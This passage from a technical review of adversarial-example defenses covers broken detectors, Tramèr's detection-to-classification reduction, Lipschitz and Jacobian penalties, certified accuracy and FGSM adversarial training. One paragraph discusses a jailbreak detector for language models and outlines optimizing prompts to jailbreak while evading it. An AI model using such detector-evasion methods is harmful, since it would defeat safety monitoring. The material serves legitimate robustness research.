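| Extra class | Detects 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | MNIST perturbation grows from 2.05 to 2.26; CIFAR-10 by less than 5% |
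| Detector network on a middle layer | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 perturbation grows from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST perturbation grows from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Detects 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST perturbation grows from 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| Blur with a 3 × 3 average | Undoes 80% of attacks on MNIST | No growth |

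Several detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. The MMD test could not distinguish 100 adversarial digits, or 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, from clean ones. Grosse and colleagues' argument implies only that a large enough sample will reveal a difference, and 10,000 was not large enough. How well trained detectors worked depended on the attack. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector, it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but they could not get it to work well against their own attack.

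Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. To attack the extra-class detector, Carlini and Wagner trained a copy on half of the training data, then used adversarial examples for that copy against a model trained on the other half. These worked 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than the same procedure needed without a detector.

Dropout was the one defense that they did not consider completely broken. Their first attack used the combined function described above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the function, which was badly scaled for gradient descent. They then drew many copies of the network with different units switched off and looked for an image that all the copies labeled with the attacker's chosen class. This attack worked 98% of the time. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 grew fivefold but remained invisible,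 while those on MNIST were nearly large enough for a person to notice.

### Signals that existed only on MNIST

The enormous scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel saw on MNIST came from the way its makers built the dataset. They centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, so even a tiny change at the border produces a huge score. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10, where the borders vary like the rest of the image, they found no difference between adversarial and natural images.

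That CIFAR-10 result doesn't necessarily contradict the 93–100% that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported, because the two tests used perturbations of very different sizes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM examples changed each of the 3,072 values by 10/255, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier needed an average length of 0.17.

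The border pixels probably also explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel's own search found no undetectable digits. If an attack moves pixels in steps of 1/255, changing a border pixel by even one step pushes the image's scores outside the permitted range. Carlini and Wagner instead changed digits only along the leading components, and the detector missed the resulting adversarial digits.

Kernel density estimation also detected adversarial images much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it works as a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and that similar classifiers were already known to resist attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of their adversarial images had a higher estimated density than the clean images they came from.

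### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Carlini and Wagner broke particular detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) asked whether detection could be much easier than classification. Here, a detector is robust for an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2.

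Take ε = 8/255 and suppose an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 per pixel to produce x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return the label it gives.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because the clean image x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but x′ is also within 4/255 of x̂, so it is within 8/255 of x. A detector robust at 8/255 gives the right label to every image it accepts within that distance of x, including x′. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

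Tramèr's classifier replaces a suspicious image with a nearby acceptable one and classifies the replacement. Defenses that purify images with generative models attempt the same thing, but Tramèr's classifier needs an exhaustive search, which is computationally infeasible for images of realistic size.

The construction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at distance ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that it labels differently. If the detector accepted an input x̂ within ε of a clean image x but labeled it wrongly, the classifier would give the same wrong label to the point halfway between them. That point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this cannot happen. The drawback is that the detector also rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust.

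Tramèr used the first result to check published claims. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%, then compared this estimate with the robust accuracy of the best classifier known in 2021 at half the perturbation budget.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Accuracy implied by the published results | Best known classifier at half the budget |
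|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST, 0.5 per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean length 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Principal components | ImageNet, 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |

Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the published results for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers claimed one. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. One of the 14, by Raghuram and colleagues, was tested against an adaptive attack, and its results still implied 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best classifier reached 10%. On MNIST, the attack was allowed changes larger than the average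 distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large could have turned many digits into real examples of another class, so the attack's failure to fool the detector more often suggests that the attack was weak.

The reduction does not prove that robust detection is impossible, or that any of the 12 claims is false. The classifier it implies may need an impractical amount of computation, and robust classification might be easier than it looks if computation were unlimited. Tramèr doubts that unlimited computation would help, because robustness seems to be limited by data. Adversarially trained networks reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. The reduction also requires a true distance between images, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto part of a picture. But for detectors with a mathematical guarantee,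 results so far closely match the factor of two. One certified detector reaches 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, while a certified classifier reaches 39% at 4/255.

### Detectors since 2025

New detectors often test how stable a prediction is instead of estimating the input's density. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across an image and average the entropy of the classifier's predictions over all the square's positions. Entropy is low when the classifier is sure of one label, so a prediction of 99% against 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while an even split between two labels has 1 bit. They found that covering part of an adversarial image changes the prediction much more than covering part of a clean one, and attributed this to adversarial examples lying close to the classifier's boundary.

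Their tests on CIFAR-10 used nine standard attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5%. These attacks target the classifier, so the figures do not measure resistance to an attacker who knows about the sliding square. Such an attacker could adapt Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout to look for an image that keeps the wrong label wherever the square falls. The attacker can also push the image further past the decision boundary, which removes the instability that the detector relies on.

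*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to language models. Its detector learns the mean and covariance of a model's internal representations for legitimate prompts, both harmless and harmful, and flags prompts whose representations lie far from that distribution. The paper reports good results against several types of jailbreak, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These results are useful evidence about the jailbreaks tested, just as Feinman and colleagues' results were about the attacks of 2017. A stricter test would optimize a prompt both to succeed as a jailbreak and to keep its distance small.

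### Whether adversarial examples are improbable

The experimental results depend on how p(x) is approximated. Kernel density estimation on a layer of network features failed to detect adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 because it did not assign them low density. A perturbation that makes the network classify a dog as a truck does so by moving the image's features among those of trucks, where density is high.

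On MNIST, border pixels made adversarial digits improbable, but only because ordinary attacks were not designed to avoid changing them. The signal detected with dropout was less accidental, since removing it on CIFAR-10 required perturbations five times as large. Both signals were features of the examples a particular attack produces, and an attacker who knew the test could find adversarial examples without them.

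None of this settles whether adversarial examples have low density under the real p(x). Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of dimensions suggests that most do, since the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in thousands of directions in which natural images do not. A detector with access to the real density would probably catch those. Tramèr's argument implies that such a detector would also come close to solving robust classification, so there is little reason to expect a simple statistic to match it. Even this detector would accept an altered digit that is as probable as the original.

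## Contractive, Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties

Filters, purifiers and detectors work in front of or beside an unchanged classifier. After Gu and Rigazio had fooled their own autoencoders, they changed how the classifier itself was trained. They started from Szegedy and colleagues' finding that deep networks can produce very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. A derivative measures how fast an output changes as the input changes. If the outputs change too fast near the training images, a natural remedy is to add the size of the derivatives to the training loss, so that the network learns to keep them small.

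### Margin, slope and the smallest perturbation

The margin M(x) is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. The label flips when the margin reaches zero. For a small perturbation r,

M(x + r) ≈ M(x) + r·∇M(x)

where ∇M is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. The shortest r that brings the margin to zero points straight down this gradient, and its length is

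M(x) / |∇M(x)|

In the earlier example of a linear unit with 784 inputs, the activation starts at −4 and every weight has magnitude 0.05. The gradient has length 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, so the boundary is 4/1.4 = 2.86 away, which is a change of 0.102 per pixel. If training halved every weight while keeping the activation at −4, the attacker would need to change each pixel by 0.204.

A penalty on the slope helps only because the ordinary classification loss also rewards large margins. Without that loss, a network could reduce the penalty by halving all of its outputs, which halves both the slope and the margin and leaves the decision boundary where it was.

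The Jacobian J of the network has one row for each class score, and ∇M is the difference between two of its rows. Let ‖J‖ be the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The margin falls fastest when the right score drops and a rival rises by the same amount. If each moves by 1, the vector of scores moves by √2 and the margin by 2, so the margin can change at most √2 times as fast as the scores. To first order, then, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a length of at least

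M(x) / (√2·‖J(x)‖)

This estimate uses only the slope at x. Suppose the margin and the slope at x are both 1, so the boundary seems to be 1 away. If the slope jumps to 100 at a distance of 0.01 from x, the label flips at a distance of about 0.02.

### Layer bounds for AlexNet

The Lipschitz constant L of the whole network is its steepest slope anywhere. Replacing ‖J(x)‖ with L in the formula turns the estimate into a theorem that no perturbation shorter than M(x)/(√2·L) can change the label. Researchers call this distance a certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both give the result for several ways of measuring a perturbation. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a network that mislabels the clean image will also mislabel every image in the certified region.

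Computing L exactly for a deep network is intractable, so Szegedy and colleagues bounded it by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch them by at most 12. A rectified linear layer stretches distances by no more than the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is easy to compute. For AlexNet they obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Leaving aside the normalization layers, the product is 792,792.

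If AlexNet scores the right class 10 points above its nearest rival, the certificate is 10/(√2 × 792,792), or about 0.000009. The smallest change an 8-bit image file can record is one step in one colour value of one pixel. That change has a length of 1/255, about 440 times the certificate, so the guarantee covers no other 8-bit image than the original.

The product is so large because it multiplies the layers' maximum stretches as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

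A bound that applies only near one image can be tighter than a global one. A rectified unit that stays off throughout the neighbourhood has no effect there, so its row of the weight matrix can be left out of the calculation. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, found that at most half the units in each layer of a small MNIST network were active for any test image. Their local bounds were typically two to three times smaller than the global one. A reduction of that size would still leave AlexNet's bound in the hundreds of thousands.

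Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalizing the layer bounds because a small bound proves that no adversarial examples exist within the certified distance. They noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, since the true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio took their penalty from the contractive autoencoder, a variant of the autoencoder that Rifai and colleagues had introduced in 2011. It penalizes the Jacobian of the internal code with respect to the input. Gu and Rigazio wanted to do the same for a classifier with output y, by minimizing the sum over the training images of

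loss + λ·‖∂y/∂x‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They judged this too expensive to train with, so they penalized each layer's Jacobian separately:

loss + λ₁·‖∂h₁/∂x‖ + λ₂·‖∂h₂/∂h₁‖ + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers. The derivative of a single rectified linear layer is just its weight matrix with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. The layer-wise penalty is thus close to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, except that it counts only the units that are on for the image in question.

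The layer-by-layer penalty takes less computation, but it has the same weakness as the product of layer bounds. It penalizes a layer for stretching a direction even if the next layer would shrink it again. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that this penalty does not guarantee the best solution to the full objective and that it limits the network's capacity.

They trained their four MNIST classifiers with the layer-wise penalty and ran their usual search for adversarial examples against each one. The table gives the typical change per pixel that the search needed to cause a misclassification, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

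| Classifier | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, contractive penalty | Perturbation, ordinary training | Perturbation, contractive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

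The search still fooled every network on 100% of the digits. It has no limit on perturbation size and continues until it succeeds, so a defense can only show progress by forcing larger perturbations. The perturbations grew by between 8% and 27%. This gain is small but credible, because the attack was aimed at the defended network, unlike the attacks in most early tests of filters and detectors. Clean error rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points in three of the four networks.

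A control experiment on the network with two layers of 200 units makes the gain look even smaller. Gu and Rigazio trained this network without the penalty, instead adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the input and hidden layers. The attack then needed a distortion of 0.099 per pixel, compared with 0.102 for the contractive network, and both networks had a clean error of 2.0%. There is only one figure for each condition, so the difference of 0.003 could easily be due to chance. Combining the noise and the penalty raised the distortion to 0.108 and the clean error to 2.2%.

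The similarity has a mathematical reason, which Gu and Rigazio noted. For small noise n, the output of the network is about y(x) + J·n. If the training loss is the squared distance from a target t, its average over the noise is about

|y(x) − t|² + σ²·‖J‖²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, and the approximation is good where the network is close to linear and already fits its target. Training on noisy images therefore penalizes the full input-output Jacobian without ever computing it. Gu and Rigazio preferred an explicit penalty because the random version needs many passes through the data.

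### Penalties on the gradient at each training image

In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed a cheaper quantity to penalize, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Their method, input-gradient regularization, minimizes

loss + λ·|∇ loss|²

The loss is a single number, so its gradient takes one backward pass, whereas a full Jacobian takes one for each class. (Penalizing the sum of the gradient's absolute values instead is, to first order, the same as training on FGSM examples.)

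Penalizing the gradient of the loss has a drawback, because that gradient also depends on how confident the network is. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin, and the length of its gradient is |∇M|/(1 + e^M). Doubling all the network's outputs leaves the decision boundary where it was. For an image with a margin of 5, it raises the margin to 10 and doubles the margin's slope, but it makes the gradient of the loss about 74 times smaller. A network can therefore lower this penalty by growing more confident, and the penalty has almost no effect on images the network already classifies with confidence.

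Jacobian regularization avoids this problem by penalizing ‖J‖² itself, which is Gu and Rigazio's full objective with the norm squared. Random projection reduces the computation needed. The method draws a random direction v in the space of class scores, computes the gradient of v·y with one backward pass, and squares its length. Multiplied by the number of classes, this equals ‖J‖² on average. A network can easily lower this penalty by doing the opposite, shrinking every output, but the classification loss works against that.

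Both methods control the slope only at the training images, so the example of a slope that jumps from 1 to 100 applies to both. They should help against perturbations small enough that the slope hardly changes, and the benefit should fade as the perturbation budget grows. FGSM is a weak test of such a network because it takes a single step based on the slope at the starting image, which training has flattened. An attack with many small steps can reach the steep part. Later methods penalize curvature to try to limit how much the slope changes near the training images.

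Another way to look beyond the training image is to penalize the range of outputs the network could produce for nearby inputs. In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) computed a box containing every possible output within a given perturbation budget and added the box's volume to the loss. They reported more resistance to the attacks they tried than with earlier sensitivity penalties, without much loss of clean accuracy. Volume is an odd measure for this purpose, though, because it is the product of the ranges of all the class scores, so it can be tiny when one score barely moves even if the others vary widely.

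None of these methods limits how much a better attack could change the model's output. Setting such a limit requires controlling the Lipschitz constant itself during training.

### Parseval networks and layers that cannot stretch

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. Cisse and colleagues built their Parseval networks on this fact in 2017. They added to the loss of each weight matrix W the penalty

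(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and β the strength of the penalty. It is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that W may rotate or reflect a vector but never changes its length. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is a known procedure for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step turns a singular value s into s·(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values run 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, so a handful of steps would be enough.

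Only a few such steps are practical after each update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The matrices therefore end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and small errors compound with depth. If each of 50 layers stretches distances by 5%, together they may stretch them elevenfold. A Parseval network is smoother than an ordinary one, but its training does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

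Later designs enforce the constraint exactly. One kind trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, because the matrix exponential of such a difference is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation by an angle that θ determines, and rotations preserve length. Another kind starts from orthogonal weights and updates them only by multiplying them by rotations.

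A network of such layers comes with a valid certificate for every input, at the cost of a single forward pass. The certificate may still be worthless, because ordinary training gives such a network tiny margins. Designers therefore also change the loss. One common choice charges the network whenever the margin falls short of what a certificate of size ε requires:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M(x))

The standard score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a margin large enough to certify a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack cannot reduce it.

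### The limits that Huster and colleagues found

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argue that constraining the product of layer bounds restricts what a network can learn. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalized the product of its two layer norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region. A heavier one reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, and extra layers helped little. The certificates were about as poor on training digits as on new ones, so the network was underfitting rather than overfitting.

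They traced the failure to functions as simple as the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A network of rectified linear units can compute it as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). If distance is measured as the largest change to any input, the first layer has a norm of 1 and the second, which adds two terms, has a norm of 2. The product is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant, so the certificate is half as large as it should be.

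No arrangement of rectified units can represent |x| if its layer norms multiply to less than 2. To prove this, Huster and colleagues added up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at each far end. They showed that this total is at most 2k for a network whose layer norms multiply to k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with ten turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 22 and needs a k of at least 11. The penalty therefore discourages every bend in the function, including harmless ones. Bounding pairs of layers together handles |x| correctly and gave better certificates on MNIST, but it still fails on functions that oscillate.

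Huster and colleagues did not conclude that limiting the Lipschitz constant is hopeless, because a small constant is compatible with perfect training accuracy. In 95% of cases, an MNIST digit differs from the nearest digit of another class by at least 0.98 in some pixel. For CIFAR-10 images, the difference is at least 0.392. Placing a cone over each training image, positive for one class and negative for the other, with the gentlest slope that keeps the cones from overlapping, gives a classifier that withstands changes of up to half those distances, 0.49 and 0.196 per pixel, on 95% of the images. They expected this classifier to do badly on new images, since it only memorizes the training images.

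### Certified accuracy in 2026

One way around the problem with |x| is to use it as the activation function. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this for some of its units and has the strongest recent results. Its weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training, and it mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position sideways or up and down. Neither the matrices nor the shifts can increase the distance between two inputs.

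The table compares their CIFAR-10 figures with those of an earlier design, the almost-orthogonal layers of Prach and Lampert. The radii are Euclidean distances.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal layers, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
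| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. Carlini and Wagner needed changes with an average length of 0.17 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The radius 36/255, or 0.14, is slightly less than that average, and 108/255 is about two and a half times it. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, the usual per-pixel limit, has a length of about 1.7, far larger than any radius in the table.

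On ImageNet, the best network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1. It has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, against 14.2% for the best earlier design in their comparison. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, changes each color value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

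Robust networks now lose almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined reaches 94.78%. They still lose a lot on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76%. Even among certified networks, there is a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. When trained without generated images, the almost-orthogonal network has by far the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius is higher than that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt.

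Making a network larger can help offset the accuracy lost to a Lipschitz constraint. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times wider raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and its clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Theory also suggests that size helps. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) recounts a result known as the law of robustness, which says that a model that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has far more parameters than training examples.

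Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. An attention layer multiplies one function of the input by another, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Researchers have, however, built attention layers with bounded slopes.

### Steep functions without pockets

Penalties on derivatives make classifiers harder to fool, and an exact Lipschitz constraint makes the gain provable. A limit on the slope rules out a small pocket next to an image, because the margin would have to fall below zero and recover within a short distance, which takes a steep slope. But functions without pockets can also benefit from these penalties, so the gain is not good evidence for the pocket explanation.

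A Jacobian penalty also helps a linear classifier, which has no pockets. The classifier's weights are its Jacobian, so weight decay is a Jacobian penalty. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013 without presenting it as a defense. As they strengthened the weight decay on a linear MNIST classifier, the perturbation needed to fool it on every training digit rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, while test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%. Test error rose this much because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and, unlike a deep network, cannot stay flat around each image.

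Dirksen and colleagues' main result bears more directly on where the steepness comes from. They studied very wide rectified networks with random weights and no bias terms. If d is the number of inputs and H the number of hidden layers, the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is, apart from a constant factor,

√d · √(1 + ln H)

A random linear function of d inputs, with weights of comparable size, has a slope of about √d. Going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies the estimated Lipschitz constant by only about 2.4, and for per-pixel perturbations the constant grows in proportion to d. The number of inputs therefore matters far more than depth in these untrained networks, as one would expect from the linear explanation. Training may make networks steeper in other ways.

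## Adversarial training with a single gradient step

Adversarial training searches for adversarial examples while the network is still learning, gives each one the label of the original image, and adds them to the training data. Contractive and Lipschitz penalties instead limit how fast the network's output can change around an image, without searching for perturbations that fool it.

### The pool of 2013

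Szegedy and colleagues compared training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, a technique from computer vision. Researchers find the training examples to which a model wrongly assigns low probability, then train it further with more weight on them. Training on randomly deformed copies of images was already common, but Szegedy and colleagues considered it inefficient because the copies resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training. An adversarial search instead adapts to the model's current errors.

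"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes training on the original data mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, a random part of which was continually replaced with new ones. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units trained this way had a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. These errors are on ordinary test digits, and the paper does not report how well the trained network resisted new adversarial examples.

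The gain appeared only when they also attacked the hidden layers. For each layer, they kept a separate pool of perturbed versions of its outputs and used it to train the layers above. Examples made for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those made for the input.

The procedure was too slow for larger experiments because each adversarial example needed its own constrained optimization and had to be regenerated as the network's weights changed. If one search takes 100 passes through the network, making a new example for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images takes 6 million passes, compared with 60,000 for an ordinary round of training.

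### A cheap approximation to the worst case

The linear explanation offered a shortcut. If the loss J is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, then FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation with one backward pass, so training can use a fresh adversarial example for every image at every update. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized

α·J(x) + (1 − α)·J(x + ε·sign(g))

where g is the gradient of J with respect to the image x, and α sets the weight of the clean image. They used α = 0.5 throughout, since this first guess worked well enough.

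Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. The sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbations that avoid this problem, such as small rotations of the input, but these reduced test error much less.

They also disagreed with the 2013 result about hidden layers. When they perturbed the hidden layers of networks whose activations have no upper limit, the networks learned larger activations. If every activation grows tenfold, a perturbation of fixed size becomes ten times smaller relative to them, and the training loss falls without the network becoming more robust. They therefore usually perturbed only the input.

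### The exact case of logistic regression

For logistic regression on two classes, the adversarial loss has a simple formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the margin be M = y·(w·x + b), where w is the vector of weights and b a constant. The ordinary loss is again ln(1 + e^(−M)). An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by ε·|w|₁, where |w|₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. The loss on the attacked image is therefore exactly

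ln(1 + e^(ε·|w|₁ − M))

(Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the whole exponent by y, which is correct only for y = 1.)

In the earlier example with 784 pixels and weights of magnitude 0.05, |w|₁ is 39.2, so with ε = 0.25 the margin falls by 9.8. An image with a margin of 4 has an ordinary loss of 0.018 and an adversarial loss of 5.8. An image with a margin of 20 has an adversarial loss of only 0.00004.

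L1 weight decay also uses |w|₁, but adds it directly to the loss. With a coefficient of 0.25, it would add 9.8 to the loss of every image, however large the margin. Adversarial training puts the term inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the margins are large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do. The overestimate is larger with several classes, because weight decay treats each class score as if the attacker could change it separately, when a single perturbation can rarely align with the weights of every class.

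The formula also shows the limits of adversarial training for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.25. A linear model can be made more robust only by shrinking its weights, which also reduces its margins, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommended adversarial training only for networks with a hidden layer.

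### The maxout results and their controls

The table gives their results for maxout networks on MNIST. The attack was FGSM with ε = 0.25, made against each trained network.

| Training | Error on FGSM digits | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| With random noise of +0.25 or −0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| With uniform random noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
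| With FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on noise hardly helped, even though the noise could change each pixel as much as the attack did. In the 784-pixel example, either kind of noise typically moves the activation less than a twentieth as far as FGSM does, so training on noise almost never exposes the network to changes as large as those the attack causes. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as hard-example mining among noisy inputs, which is close to the 2013 argument.

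Weight decay was the other control. A coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of the ε used in adversarial training, was so strong that the network could not get below 5% training error. Smaller coefficients let the network train successfully but did not improve its test error.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits, reducing the original network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation digits to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had levelled off. Test error averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training.

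The 17.9% figure is the error under the same attack that the network had trained on. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not report a test with the slower optimization attack of 2013 or any other multi-step attack. In its transfer results, FGSM examples made for the ordinary network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made for the trained network itself. An attacker who knows a network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and Athalye and colleagues later listed the reverse as a sign of gradient masking. The gap is small and comes from a single pair of networks, so it is at most a hint of a problem.

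### FGSM training as a gradient penalty

For a small ε, the loss at the FGSM example is

J(x + ε·sign(g)) ≈ J(x) + ε·g·sign(g) = J(x) + ε·|g|₁

because multiplying each entry of g by its own sign and adding the products gives the sum of the absolute values. Putting this into the mixed objective gives

α·J(x) + (1 − α)·(J(x) + ε·|g|₁) = J(x) + (1 − α)·ε·|g|₁

To first order, FGSM training is ordinary training plus an L1 penalty on the input gradient, with coefficient (1 − α)·ε. For the maxout networks, the coefficient was 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

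Ross and Doshi-Velez's input-gradient regularization has the same form but uses the squared Euclidean length of the gradient. The appropriate measure of length depends on the attacker's budget. A limit on the change to each pixel leads to the sum of the gradient's absolute values, while a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length leads to the gradient's Euclidean length. Adversarial training, the defense most closely associated with the linear explanation, is therefore closely related to the smoothness penalties that Gu and Rigazio developed after abandoning the small-pockets explanation. Success with either method is evidence that smaller slopes help, regardless of why the slopes were large.

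The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as ε grows. For the same linear unit with a margin of 4, the exact adversarial loss at ε = 1/255 is 0.0211 and the approximation gives 0.0209. At ε = 0.25, the exact loss is 5.8 and the approximation gives 0.19. Because the unit is linear, this error comes entirely from the curvature of the logistic loss. At the values of ε used on MNIST, FGSM training is much more demanding than a gradient penalty, because the network has to correctly classify a real point at distance ε. But the network is tested only at that one point, which leads to the failures below.

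### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training to ImageNet. The trained networks resisted single-step attacks, but they classified adversarial images better than clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to use.

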